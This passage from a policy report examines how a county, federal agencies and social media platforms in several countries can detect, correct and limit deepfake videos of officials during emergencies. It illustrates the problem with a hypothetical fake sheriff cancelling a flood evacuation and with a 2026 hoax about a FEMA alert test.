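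Pamment recommends giving each judgement its own confidence level (high, medium or low). The county might have high confidence that the video is fake, because the sheriff is in the room, but low confidence about who made it. It should announce that the video is fake without speculating about who made it. Wrongly naming a foreign government or a local activist would give people a reason to doubt the rest of the statement.

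If a video appears to show the sheriff cancelling an evacuation order, the county's emergency manager can respond before finding out whether it is real. He knows whether he has cancelled his own order, so he can immediately repeat that it is in force. Once the sheriff confirms that the video is fake, he can announce that too. The immediate statement is reliable only if the sheriff cannot cancel the order alone, so the county should settle who has that authority before the flood season.

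### What a delay costs

A simple model gives a rough idea of how quickly a correction has to appear. Suppose that a fake gets most of its attention at the start, and that the number of new views per hour halves every H hours. Adding up the views from its release until time t, and dividing by all the views it will ever get, gives the share already spent when the correction arrives:

1 − 2^(−t/H)

| Correction arrives after | H = 30 minutes | H = 2 hours | H = 12 hours |
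|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 16% | 3% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 29% | 6% |
| 2 hours | 94% | 50% | 11% |
| 6 hours | over 99.9% | 87.5% | 29% |
| 24 hours | practically all | over 99.9% | 75% |

If 1,000 residents would eventually see the fake sheriff and H is two hours, about 160 will have seen him after 30 minutes and 875 after six hours. If the county takes another ten minutes to check with the sheriff, and so publishes its warning after 40 minutes instead of 30, about 47 more people will see the fake before the warning. The delay is usually worthwhile, because wrongly denouncing a genuine statement would mislead everyone who trusts the county.

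News outlets had contradicted the fake Trump message by the evening of 15 November, and FEMA answered the blackout rumour on 16 November. Even if attention to the post halved only every 12 hours, a correction one day after it appeared would miss 75% of that attention, and a correction two days after would miss 94%.

Actual fakes spread less predictably than this curve suggests. A clip may have almost no viewers until a famous account shares it, so a correction six hours after the upload could still be early. Copies on another platform start a new curve. The correction also needs time to spread, and it may never reach some of the people who saw the fake. The formula also counts views without measuring belief, so someone who laughed at the sheriff's odd voice counts the same as someone who believed the clip and unpacked the car.

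The model also doesn't account for the deadline a flood imposes. Suppose the fake cancellation appears at 2:20 pm and the dam is likely to fail at 5 pm. If a household needs 40 minutes to get ready and 20 minutes to drive clear, the correction has to reach them by 4 pm. If views of the fake have a two-hour half-life, a third of them would have happened by 3:30, but all those viewers would still have time to leave. By 4:30, even a perfectly worded correction would be too late for many of them, whatever share of the views was still to come.

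### Whether to answer at all

Pamment warns that a denial can spread the falsehood it is meant to stop, and that the public often corrects a false claim without help. His example for British communicators sorts claims by priority. A low-priority claim has limited circulation and might affect how people see a department, so staff monitor it and prepare a statement in case they need one. A medium-priority claim is trending and could do harm if nobody challenges it, so staff respond. A high-priority claim poses a significant risk to the public and is likely to attract media attention, so it calls for an immediate response across government.

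These thresholds suit a ministry better than a county dealing with a leaking dam. A fake video saying that an evacuation is cancelled could lead to several deaths even if only 40 people see it and none of them are journalists. In an emergency, the possible harm should be enough to justify a response, regardless of media interest.

By that standard, the fake Trump message deserved a direct answer. Pamment's list of example risks includes rumours urging people to withdraw their money at once, and he rates the danger to public safety as high because panic withdrawals could lead to unrest. The message gave Americans that same advice two days before several banks had technical trouble.

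Official guidance differs on whether governments should respond by default. Pamment wants "a clear and compelling need to act" before the government responds, and does not want officials to become arbiters of truth. By contrast, in its safety standard for nuclear emergencies, *General Safety Requirements Part 7*, the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tells governments to arrange to identify and address widespread rumours as far as practicable, especially those that could lead people to take more drastic action than the danger warrants. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, FEMA went further and published a page that listed rumours and answered them in more than 15 languages.

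Much of the difference comes from what each was written for. Pamment's advice covers everything a government does, including policies that people are entitled to attack, and a ministry that rebutted every critic would look like a censor. The IAEA's advice is for emergencies in which people can hurt themselves by acting on a rumour. For an evacuation, the IAEA's default is better.

Staying silent can also do harm. In an April 2026 commentary for the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience, an emergency communication specialist describes the 2018 floods in Kerala, India, which killed nearly 500 people. WhatsApp messages falsely claimed that a dam was about to burst. Worried householders blocked the roads as they tried to escape, and false reports of road closures slowed rescuers. This happened without anyone impersonating an official, although a fake official would probably have made the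 rumour more convincing.

Officials can compare the risk that a denial will spread a fake with the benefit of correcting it. Suppose that 200 of the town's 4,000 residents have seen the fake sheriff and 60 of them believe him. The county sends everyone a denial, which persuades 30 of the 60 believers. The other 3,800 residents hear about the video for the first time. The denial does more harm than good only if it misleads more than 30 of them, or about one in 127, perhaps because they skim it and remember only the words "sheriff" and "cancelled".

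If only 20 people have seen the video and six believe it, the denial corrects three of them. It would do net harm if it misled more than about one in 1,300 of the people who had not seen the video. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out everyone who would have seen the fake later, but it shows why a denial that is sensible at 3 pm can be premature at 2:25.

The county can avoid much of the dilemma by repeating the true instruction without mentioning the fake, an approach Pamment calls a counter-narrative. "The evacuation order is in force. Leave now by Hill Road" tells nobody new about the video but still contradicts it for people who have seen it. Some of those people will assume that the sheriff in the video spoke after the county sent its message, so the county should say the video is fake once it sees signs that people are turning back.

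### Publishing the correction and asking platforms for help

FEMA's post on X about the November test was a good correction in several respects. It gave the test's time and length (one minute), said nobody had to do anything, and briefly denied the rumours: "No blackouts, no secret emergencies." James (2026), in *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today's Emergency Alert Test*, adds that the test would not reach mobile phones. This was worth publicising because anyone who received a phone alert that afternoon would then have known it was not part of the test.

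On Facebook the agency joked, "We love a good fan theory as much as anyone". A joke may persuade people to share a correction, but people frightened enough to fill the bath with water could feel mocked. Pamment advises governments to give facts without ridiculing or blaming anyone.

In its posts, FEMA answered the rumours about the test and the blackout but did not mention the message in Trump's name. Vice President JD Vance said on 16 November that people did not need to build bunkers or rush to buy food, and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, made a similar point. Neither is reported to have mentioned the screenshot or its advice to withdraw cash. Someone looking for an official denial of the screenshot would have found only general reassurance.

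Some of that reassurance was confusing. Vance said he saw no crisis coming but that people had to be prepared for everything. Mullin told Americans they did not need to stockpile. Britain had just launched a campaign asking households to keep three days of supplies, and France and Germany were giving similar advice. Watford reports that this left some Americans unsure whether to do the same. A clearer message would have denied the false claim while still recommending basic supplies: "There is no 90-day blackout. Keep the few days of food and water you would want for a winter storm."

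A correction needs to appear in more than one place, since people check one source against another. The county can put the same sentence in a phone alert, at the top of its website and on local radio, and have deputies say it at the roadblocks. The website should show when staff last updated it, so residents can tell whether its information is newer than the video.

Reaching people where the authority has no account also helps. To counter the second-hand sales rumour, British tax officials worked with influencers on TikTok and Reddit, asked newspapers to correct their articles and made a myth-busting video. Their first post had more than a million views and later videos more than 850,000. Pamment presents this as a success, and members of the public did start sharing the correct guidance, but view counts don't measure how many people changed their minds.

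During the 2024 riots in Britain, the government paid for advertisements on four platforms and reached 28.7 million adults in a week. The messages mostly warned people against violence. Pamment reports that video with directive text was twice as effective as video that relied on sound, but he doesn't say what viewers did afterwards. Text also has an advantage in an evacuation, because it can be read by deaf residents and by people who are in a noisy car or have the sound off.

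Platforms can limit how many more people see a fake. During the 2024 riots, British officials referred posts that seemed to break the platforms' own rules. Before reporting a fake, a county should save the video, since deletion can also destroy the evidence. It should then send the address of every copy it has found, along with the sheriff's denial and any original footage. The request should cover only the impersonation, not residents' complaints that the evacuation is a mistake. The platforms' obligations then depend on the law and their own policies.

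The county shouldn't wait for a platform to answer its request to remove the video before issuing a public correction. Removal protects people who have not yet seen the video, but it doesn't tell those who have that it was fake, and some may take its disappearance as a sign that the county is hiding something.

### Announcing that it is over

On the afternoon of 17 November, FEMA (2026) announced that the test was complete and that the public did not need to do anything. It said it would next review the results with the FCC. The dull wording suited a statement meant to reassure people who had spent the day waiting for a catastrophe.

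Telling the public that a fake has been dealt with is harder during a real emergency. If the county announces that "the incident is over", meaning the video, some residents will think the flood is over. The closing message should give the status of both: "The false video has been removed. The evacuation order remains in force."

Afterwards, the county can publish a short account of what the fake claimed, when staff noticed it and how they confirmed it was false. The research on false alarms suggests that an honest explanation protects trust in the next warning. The times also help the county find delays in its own response. If staff found the video after five minutes but needed an hour to get a correction approved, better monitoring software will not help much. Pamment asks governments to evaluate how they handled the incident as well as what they published.

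### What warnings and corrections achieve

Authorities can also prebunk, which means warning people about a likely falsehood before they encounter it. Ukraine's government did this two weeks before the Zelensky surrender video appeared. The AIDR commentary argues that emergency agencies should prebunk routinely. The commentary was partly a response to an AI-generated video of an Australian Federal Police press conference that circulated after the Bondi shooting.

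According to the commentary, Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022) found that passive prebunking, such as social media posts or a spokesperson's warning, reduced belief in and sharing of false climate claims by 33%. The reduction was 75% for active methods, such as workshops or games in which people practise spotting manipulation. The cited article reviews existing evidence, so the figures probably come from different studies and may not be directly comparable.

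Even if both figures are right, the stronger method may not be the better choice for a county. If posts and radio announcements reach 60% of residents and workshops reach 5%, the posts and announcements would reduce belief across the county by about 20% and the workshops by about 4%. Workshops might make more sense for a small group whose mistakes are especially harmful, such as dispatchers and school principals.

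These results concern claims about climate change, which people have time to consider. They don't show whether a prebunk would stop a family from obeying a fake sheriff, or whether it would also make them doubt the real one. A warning that only says "beware of fake videos" encourages suspicion, so a county can reduce the risk of that doubt by adding a rule residents can check, such as "we will always announce a cancellation by phone alert."

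The evidence on corrections is mixed. In the American experiments on the liar's dividend, a fact-check erased the benefit that politicians gained from falsely dismissing reports as misinformation. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, by the psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky, describes three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or another wrong, and some were warned that the video was fake. The warnings helped, but many of the people who were warned still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including people who believed the warning.

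This is worrying for emergency managers, because a "deepfake" label is the quickest correction a platform can offer. The participants, though, were judging a stranger and had little else to go on, whereas officials can give residents below a dam a true instruction to replace the false one. "The sheriff's order is to leave by Hill Road" would probably work better than "that video is fake", although the experiments did not test evacuation orders. Participants also received the warnings before they saw the video, while a county's correction nearly always comes later, when some residents have already acted.

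### When many people distrust the official

All of this assumes that people will believe the authority's correction. Only around 30% of people in Britain say they trust the government, according to Pamment. In the United States, President Trump, whom the forgers imitated, had spread fakes himself. In another *Fact Check* (2026), Lead Stories confirmed that he had posted an AI-generated video of soldiers kneeling in prayer in front of planes, months after fact-checkers debunked it in April 2026. Anyone who knew this had less reason to treat his account as a reliable record.

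On 18 November Trump told people who were stockpiling to "relax" and described the outages as "individual events". According to Political Wire's *Trump Tells Americans to ‘Relax’ Regarding Outages* (2026), he added that nobody would have mentioned such failures under his predecessor, Joe Biden, and called Biden's administration incompetent and corrupt. That may have calmed his supporters, but it turned a safety message into a political one and gave people who dislike him a new reason to ignore it.

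The news that week also made a blanket reassurance like "Everything's good" hard to believe. On 16 November CNN reported US intelligence that Iran was developing plans to attack senior officials in Washington with a radioactive or chemical weapon. Iran denied it, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he did not believe the capital faced an imminent threat. On 18 November the director of national intelligence told Congress that Iranian threats against Americans had increased substantially.

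According to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's report *美国将遭遇“90天大停电”？* (2026), Mullin told CNBC that the failures were not cyberattacks. He said companies and agencies were putting new technology on old computer systems that could not always cope. People could compare this explanation with the companies' own statements. Microsoft, for example, had also blamed technical problems.

A distrusted authority does best with statements that people can check for themselves. FEMA's correction included one, perhaps by accident. FEMA predicted a one-minute interruption at about 2:20 pm and no blackout, and by 2:30 anyone with a radio and a working light could see that the prediction was right. People could also check the September notice, which proved that officials had chosen the date before any of the outages. They had no similar way to check Vance's statement that he saw no crisis coming.

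Other people can also deliver the message. For the measles outbreak, the UK Health Security Agency made videos with clinicians, which community leaders shared on TikTok and in WhatsApp groups. A county whose sheriff is unpopular could ask the dam's engineer, a local doctor or a pastor to speak. The county should approach them months earlier, because a pastor who receives an urgent request from a stranger at 2:30 pm should suspect that it is fake.

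It is hard to say how well the November corrections worked. The test went ahead, the blackout never came, and no report describes a run on the banks. But on 19 November, three days after FEMA's denial, shoppers were rushing to the warehouse stores Sam's Club and Costco for survival supplies, according to *Shoppers stocking up on doomsday supplies, but is it really necessary?* (Matarese, 2026). A day later, *Shoppers were panic-buying after ground stop, tech outages, analysts say* (Miller, 2026) linked the buying to the outages themselves.

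Miller's explanation is plausible. People who have just lived through a grounded airline system and a failed banking app have reason to buy bottled water even without a forged message. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, also warned against assuming that people believed the viral posts, and told Watford that the average conspiracy theory "dies on the vine". Hourly figures for cash withdrawals might be better evidence of the fake Trump message's effect than the queues at Costco. The message mentioned food but also told people to empty their bank accounts, and the outages alone gave them less reason to do that before the banks had trouble on 16 November.

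## What platforms must do during a crisis

A county that finds a fake video of its sheriff on Facebook can report it, but whether the company has to act depends on where the viewers live. In the European Union, the European Commission can order the largest platforms to respond to a crisis. In Britain, each platform decides when a crisis has begun. American law requires very little of platforms. Officials in Singapore and India can order corrections or removals even when there is no crisis.

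| Regime | Who decides | What counts | How long | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 36 | European Commission, on the advice of national regulators | Serious threat to public security or health in the EU or a significant part of it | Three months, plus up to three more | The platform, in the EU's courts |
| EU, Article 48 | Whoever the voluntary protocol names | Extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or health | As the protocol says | Platforms can decline to join |
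| UK crisis measures | Each platform, for its own service | Serious threat to public safety, linked to a surge in certain illegal or harmful content | Up to 90 days | Platforms can use other methods, and users can appeal against removals |
| United States | Nobody | No crisis definition that binds platforms | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Singapore | Any government minister | A false statement of fact, if acting is in the public interest | Until the minister or a court cancels the order | The recipient, first to the minister and then in court |
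| India | A court or senior official, or the person imitated | Unlawful content or impersonation | Removal within two or three hours | Platforms and users, in court |

### Europe's power for very large emergencies

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has two articles on crises. Article 36 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It works in five steps:

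1. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, recommends action.
2. The Commission decides which companies must act and publishes its decision.
3. Each company assesses whether its service contributes significantly to the threat.
4. If it does, the company chooses proportionate measures and applies them.
5. The company reports to the Commission on what it did and what effect that had.

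Under Article 36, the company chooses which measures to take, so Beaty slightly overstates the Commission's power in describing it as a power to make platforms change their recommendation systems and boost official information. The Commission can tell the company to reconsider if the measures don't work, but it can't use Article 36 to make Facebook delete a particular fake. One measure the Act suggests is prominently marking deepfakes of real people, which the largest platforms are supposed to consider even when there is no crisis.

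Natural disasters can count as crises under Article 36, and the Act's preamble mentions earthquakes and hurricanes. But the threat has to affect the EU or a significant part of it. Floods across several countries might qualify. A leaking dam above a town of 4,000 almost certainly would not, and regulators probably wouldn't meet in time to respond before it failed.

The Commission proposed this power in 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Civil liberties groups objected that the Commission could declare an emergency across the EU on its own. In response, the final text required the regulators' recommendation and added the three-month limit. By the end of 2025 the Commission had not used Article 36, despite the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, so nobody knows how quickly the five steps would go. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, it instead issued a recommendation asking national authorities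 to coordinate.

Article 48 provides for voluntary protocols, which platforms and authorities draw up and test in advance. Platforms might display official information prominently, name a contact for the crisis or assign more moderators. Each protocol must set out what triggers it, when it ends, how it protects free expression and how participants will report publicly afterwards. Displaying official information is the most useful of these measures against a deepfake of an official, because the platform can do it before anyone has established that the video is fake.

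In November 2025 the Commission announced an "incidents and crisis protocol" under the Act, as part of a package called the European Democracy Shield. The protocol was meant to help authorities coordinate their responses to large cross-border information operations. At that stage it was a plan, and the announcement gave platforms no new duties.

### Britain leaves the decision to each platform

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published its *Crisis response protocol* (2026) on 9 June 2026. The protocol defines a crisis as an exceptional event that seriously endangers the public in the UK. The threat must also be highly likely to have come from, or to cause, a significant increase in platform content involving terrorism, hate, foreign interference, or harassment, stalking, threats and abuse. For services that children are likely to use, abusive, hateful and violent content also counts.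 Local emergencies can qualify, as can events abroad that endanger people in the UK.

In its *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026), Ofcom asks large platforms with a medium risk of the relevant illegal content, and platforms of any size with a high risk, to write an internal crisis plan, which they need not publish. The plan should list the signs of a crisis that staff will watch for, name a response team with senior members, and describe what the team will do. Ofcom suggests moving moderators onto the crisis, reviewing trending posts and searching for keywords.

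The team should start work "as soon as reasonably practicable". The measures don't include the eight-hour limit that the think tank Demos had asked for. That limit would not have helped the couple below the dam, who have three hours.

Large platforms should also open a dedicated channel for the police, but only once they decide that a crisis is happening or likely. If the police are the first to learn of a deepfake of a chief constable, they need another way to reach the platform. Ofcom lists information from police and civil emergency bodies among the signs of a crisis that a platform might watch for, so a well-prepared platform would already have given them a number to call.

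When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if that comes first, the platform should review what it did and record its key decisions. If the emergency lasts longer, the platform then handles it as part of its ordinary moderation. Ofcom can ask for the review, but the platform doesn't have to publish it or submit it routinely, so a council whose warning was removed by mistake may never learn why.

These measures are inexpensive. Ofcom's estimates for a large platform add up to between £14,400 and £47,000 for writing the plan, training the team, opening the police channel and reviewing one crisis.

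Some consultation respondents feared that Ofcom or the government would gain emergency powers. Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes*, confirms that the measures do not let Ofcom declare a crisis. A minister can have Ofcom order platforms to publish a statement on how they are responding to a threat. A platform should take such an order into account, but may still conclude that there is no crisis on its service. Ofcom also rejected a central body to declare crises. It argued that no such body can monitor every platform around the clock, and that harmful posts may surge on one service but barely appear on another.

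That argument makes sense for a riot organised on one messaging app, but it is weaker for a flood, where the danger is the same whichever app people use. If Facebook activates its plan at 2:30 pm and another platform waits until evening, the fake cancellation can keep spreading on the second platform.

The measures took effect on 2 November, after the regulator issued them on 12 October, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a tracker by the law firm Reed Smith. Ministers had laid the draft before Parliament on 18 June, and either House had 40 days to reject it. The regulator could not have issued the measures if either House had voted against them.

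Even so, "must" overstates what the codes require. DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes*, from the government's technology department, describes them as recommendations. A platform that follows them counts as meeting its legal duties, but it may use other methods if it can show that they are equally effective. Ignoring the codes does not in itself make a platform liable, although courts and the regulator have to take them into account.

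### Why a deepfaked official may not count

Several organisations asked Ofcom to cover environmental disasters, pandemics and misinformation. Ofcom refused because its codes can only help platforms meet their duties under the Online Safety Act, which concern illegal content and content harmful to children. A flood can still be part of a crisis if it is directly linked to a surge in such content, for example calls to attack a minority blamed for the flood, but false advice alone is not enough.

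So the treatment of a fake official depends on details that have little to do with the danger. The Act separately makes it a crime to send a message the sender knows to be false, intending to cause the audience non-trivial harm, but that offence is not on the list for the crisis measures. The table shows the likely outcome in four cases.

| What appears online | Illegal? | On the crisis list? |
|---|---|---|
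| A fake chief constable urges people to attack a mosque | Yes | Yes, as hate or threats |
| A foreign government's fake minister cancels a flood evacuation | Probably | Yes, as foreign interference |
| A local hoaxer's fake minister cancels the same evacuation | Possibly, as a harmful false message | No |
| A resident shares the hoaxer's video, believing it | Probably not | No |

The second and third videos could be identical, but whether the platform's crisis plan covers each one depends on who made it, which people usually find out last.

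The platform still has its ordinary duties. It must take down illegal content swiftly once it knows about it, and its own rules against impersonation may be enough to remove the hoaxer's video. But the hoaxer's victims lack the senior team and the dedicated police channel.

The regulator's reading of its powers seems right, and stretching "illegal content" to cover false flood advice would invite a legal challenge. Parliament could fill the gap by adding one narrow category of illegal content, the knowing impersonation of an official who gives safety instructions, without covering misinformation as a whole.

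Moderating posts faster also leads to more mistakes. Ofcom accepts that platforms may wrongly remove more lawful posts during a crisis, and considers this likely to be proportionate because crises are rare. For an emergency service, the worst such error would be a moderator mistaking a genuine evacuation video for a deepfake and removing it.

### The United States and the limits on asking

No American official can declare a crisis that obliges a social media company to remove or promote a post. A president can declare an emergency under the Stafford Act, which releases disaster aid, or under the National Emergencies Act. Neither law specifies how platforms must handle synthetic media that impersonates officials.

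Two other laws explain most of the gap. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post, so a family that stayed home because of the fake could rarely sue the platform that showed it. It also protects platforms that remove the fake in good faith. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make platforms remove speech, including much false speech.

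Legal protection for falsehood has limits. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the leading opinion distinguished it from laws against impersonating government officers. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act doesn't cover a deepfake of a sheriff canceling an evacuation, but it suggests that Congress could write a similarly narrow rule for fake safety orders, with an exception for obvious parody.

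In the meantime, officials can ask platforms to act, and the lawsuit *Missouri v. Biden* concerned how far they may go in pressing them. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to censor posts about Covid-19, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop. Lower courts ordered federal officials to stop. In 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that order because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their harm. It did not decide whether the government had broken the law. The lawsuit continued after that ruling, although the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* describes it as dismissed at that point.

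It ended in a settlement. Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) reports that Judge Terry Doughty accepted the agreement on 25 March. The text of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* is much narrower than the publicity around it:

- It binds the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA, for ten years.
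- They may not threaten Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, and they may not direct or veto the companies' moderation decisions.
- It protects only posts by the plaintiffs, including Missouri and Louisiana officials acting in their official roles.
- The agencies may still give platforms information to use as they wish, and may still say publicly that a post is wrong.
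- Before asking the court to enforce the agreement, a plaintiff has to give the agency at least 15 business days to investigate and fix the problem.

The parties also agreed that the settlement is not evidence about who was right. The Justice Department (2026) nevertheless stressed in its announcement the district court's finding that officials had likely caused platforms to remove some plaintiffs. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory* calls the Supreme Court's decision a clear loss for the plaintiffs and the settlement an attempt by a friendly administration to manufacture a win. The Brownstone Institute, on the other side of the dispute, also dismissed the concessions as "decorative", according to Cowboy State Daily.

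The decree doesn't directly change anything for a county with a leaking dam. It doesn't bind counties, FEMA or the FCC, and it protects the forger only if he is one of the plaintiffs. Even CISA could tell Facebook that the sheriff denies making the video.

The constitutional rule behind the decree matters more than the decree itself because it applies to every official. In a 2024 case about New York's insurance regulator, the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. A county can safely write, "This video is fake. The sheriff's statement is attached. Please apply your rule on impersonation." It should not mention an upcoming council vote on the company's new data centre, because the company could take that as a threat.

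### A proposal to put signed warnings first

One way to avoid arguments about removal is to promote the genuine message instead. In July 2026 eight undergraduates at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Oh, Kolla and colleagues, in *AI-Accelerated Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios*, proposed a system for doing this:

1. Agencies sign their emergency messages, using a standard such as C2PA.
2. The system switches on when there is a declared emergency under the Stafford Act or the National Emergencies Act.
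3. Platforms recognise the signature automatically, add a visible badge, and place the message high in feeds and notifications in the affected area.
4. The priority ends automatically when the declaration does.
5. A public report then explains how well the technology worked and how many people the messages reached.

The FCC would work with the FEMA office that runs IPAWS to negotiate the arrangements with platforms in advance. Oh and colleagues also want the Department of Homeland Security to plan for particular falsehoods, such as false warnings of dam failure during a flood, and to fund tools that alert local emergency managers to surges in dangerous claims.

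An agency could upload the digitally signed original of its evacuation video, and the platform could check the signature before compressing the file. The platform could then show residents the real order before anybody noticed a fake, and nobody would have to judge whether a stranger's video was true.

As written, though, the proposal wouldn't work for the town below the dam. It requires signatures from federal and state agencies and critical infrastructure, but does not mention counties, which usually order evacuations. To prevent political misuse, it bars elected officials from signing. Most American sheriffs are elected, so most couldn't sign a video about an evacuation in their own county. And a Stafford Act declaration normally starts with a governor's request to the president, a process that could easily take longer than the three hours before the dam fails.

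The National Emergencies Act has the opposite problem, because declarations under it can last for decades. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025 because each president had renewed it. If any such declaration were enough to activate the system, it could stay on permanently and the automatic expiry would have little effect. Oh and colleagues chose formal declarations to keep the definition of a crisis from expanding, but declarations under this Act would allow it to expand.

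An alert sent through IPAWS is a better trigger. The county's alerts already carry a verified signature, a defined area and an expiry time, so platforms could show each one to users in that area until it expires. The county would not need a presidential declaration, and the priority would last for hours instead of months.

### Whether compelled priority would survive in court

Oh and colleagues say all their recommendations rely on voluntary arrangements. But they also say a voluntary agreement cannot make platforms give the messages priority, so they ask Congress to make participation compulsory. Compulsory participation raises very different legal questions from voluntary participation.

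A voluntary agreement is fairly safe. A platform can choose to promote a flood warning just as a newspaper can choose to print one, provided nobody threatens it for refusing.

In defense of the compulsory version, the students argue that *Missouri v. Biden* "ruled" against government pressure to remove speech, and that requiring platforms to promote official messages is different. The case is a poor authority because the settlement decided nothing about the law. The distinction is also of limited help, because the First Amendment restricts compelled speech as well as censorship. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts in a main feed as expression. A law requiring platforms to put government posts at the top would interfere with that choice.

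The students call the duty "content-neutral", meaning that it would apply whatever a message said. A court might well disagree, since the duty would apply only to emergency instructions from the government. If so, the government would have to show that it had a compelling reason and had chosen the least restrictive way to act on it.

Saving lives is a compelling reason. The second requirement is harder to meet. Platforms could point out that officials already have phone alerts and broadcast warnings, and can buy advertisements, as the British government did during the 2024 riots. The government could reply that people who receive a short phone alert look online for confirmation, where they may see the fake. This is a good answer, but it would be stronger with evidence that a notice in people's feeds changes how many of them evacuate. No one seems to have tested that during an evacuation.

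There are precedents for making companies carry messages. Broadcasters have to transmit national emergency alerts, and in the 1990s the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. Neither precedent fits platforms exactly, because broadcasters use public airwaves under licence, and the cable law protected private stations rather than the government's own messages.

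The outcome would probably depend on how much of the feed the law controlled. A requirement to show people in the danger area a labelled notice for a few hours, containing the text of an evacuation order, would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, because the platform could still add its own comment and nobody would mistake the county's words for the company's. A duty to rank all official posts first throughout a declared emergency would be much more vulnerable, because it could cover a governor's general claims that the response was going well.

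### Corrections in Singapore and deadlines in India

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, passed in 2019, gives ministers far stronger powers. A minister who considers a statement of fact false and thinks it is in the public interest to act can order the person who posted it to publish a correction, and can also order a platform to show the correction to users who see the post. The original post usually stays up with a notice that links to the government's account of the facts, but ministers can also order its removal.

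A correction order is an attractive tool against a fake video of a sheriff. Anyone who opened the video after the order took effect would see the denial beside it, whether or not they followed the county's account. Adding a correction also avoids having to remove the video, which people may take as evidence of a cover-up.

But the law requires no emergency, and its broad definition of the public interest includes preventing a loss of public confidence in the government's work. The first orders, in late 2019, went to opposition politicians and government critics. Recipients have to comply while they challenge an order, first by asking the minister to change it and then in the High Court. The court can cancel an order if the statement was true or an opinion, but the Act does not list grounds for cancelling a correction that was merely unnecessary. A critic who makes a small factual error therefore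 has little defence, even if the main point is fair.

In India, amended rules that took effect in February 2026 give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court order or a notice from an authorised official. If someone complains that a post impersonates them, including with an altered image, the limit is two hours, down from 24. An impersonated official can make this complaint personally, without a government order. A platform that misses a deadline risks losing its legal protection for what users post.

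These deadlines are among the shortest anywhere, but they would still be too long for the dam emergency. Suppose the rate of new views of the fake halves every two hours. Beaty cites research suggesting that engagement with viral posts can fade even faster. Half the views would come before the two-hour deadline, and about 65% before the three-hour one. If the fake appeared at 2:20 pm and the sheriff complained at once, the platform could comply with the law by removing it at 4:20, when some households could no longer leave safely.

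The deadlines also encourage mistakes. When somebody claims that a genuine video is fake, a moderator with a two-hour deadline has little time to check, and the company risks more by leaving the video up than by taking it down. India requires government removal notices to come from senior officers and to give reasons, which helps prevent careless orders but is less effective against an officer who has a reason to hide something.

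### Crisis modes and the companies' own rules

Platforms can act without waiting for a law. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Beaty proposes a "crisis mode" for feeds. In an affected region, platforms would slow the viral spread of posts that mention the hazard, place official alerts at the top of searches and timelines, and make people click through a warning before reposting unverified content.

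Even a small obstacle can make a large difference. Imagine that each share of a video leads on average to 1.2 more, so that it keeps spreading. If the extra click puts off a quarter of the people who would have shared it, each share leads to only 0.9 more, and the expected total is

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 shares

The same calculation applies to genuine warnings. A resident's post that Hill Road is blocked would be unverified and mention the hazard, so crisis mode might also stop it after ten shares. Beaty acknowledges that social media saves lives in disasters by helping responders find stranded people and map damage. A platform could interfere with fewer genuine warnings by requiring the click only for videos of officials giving instructions, and by exempting those from accounts it has already checked.

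Beaty also suggests that when platforms learn a post is false, they notify the accounts that have already viewed it. This may be the most valuable part of the proposal for a fake video of a sheriff. Unlike the county, the platform knows which residents saw the video, so it could send them the correction directly, and the county would not have to spread the false claim to everyone else.

Under the last part of the proposal, platforms would stop sharing advertising revenue for fast-spreading, unverified posts during a crisis, and might give it to emergency channels and local newsrooms. This would discourage people who post false tsunami reports for income, but not a hostile government or a prankster who wants to keep residents from evacuating, since neither needs the revenue.

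X has adopted a narrow version of the idea. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, it said it would suspend creators from revenue sharing for 90 days if they posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-made. The rule does not mention floods or fires. The company's 2022 crisis misinformation policy, introduced when it was still called Twitter, also began with armed conflict. That policy put warnings over false posts and stopped recommending them.

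Meta adopted a crisis protocol in the same year, after pressure from its Oversight Board, which Meta funds and which independently reviews its moderation decisions. The protocol lets the company assess how serious a crisis is and temporarily change its moderation. But Meta decides when to use the protocol, and a county emergency manager has no right to demand it.

A later case before the Board shows how such rules can fail in a fast-moving war. In June 2025, during the Israel-Iran fighting, a Facebook page posted an AI-made video that seemed to show heavy damage in Haifa, Israel. Meta left it up without the label it uses for high-risk AI content. The Board overturned that decision in 2026 and criticised Meta for relying too heavily on users to disclose AI use and on staff to escalate individual posts. The video did not imitate an official, but a video impersonating a general would have gone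 through the same process. The Board's decision may improve the rules for the next war, but it came long after the fighting had ended, and a review of that kind can't serve as an emergency appeal.

### When the official is the one lying

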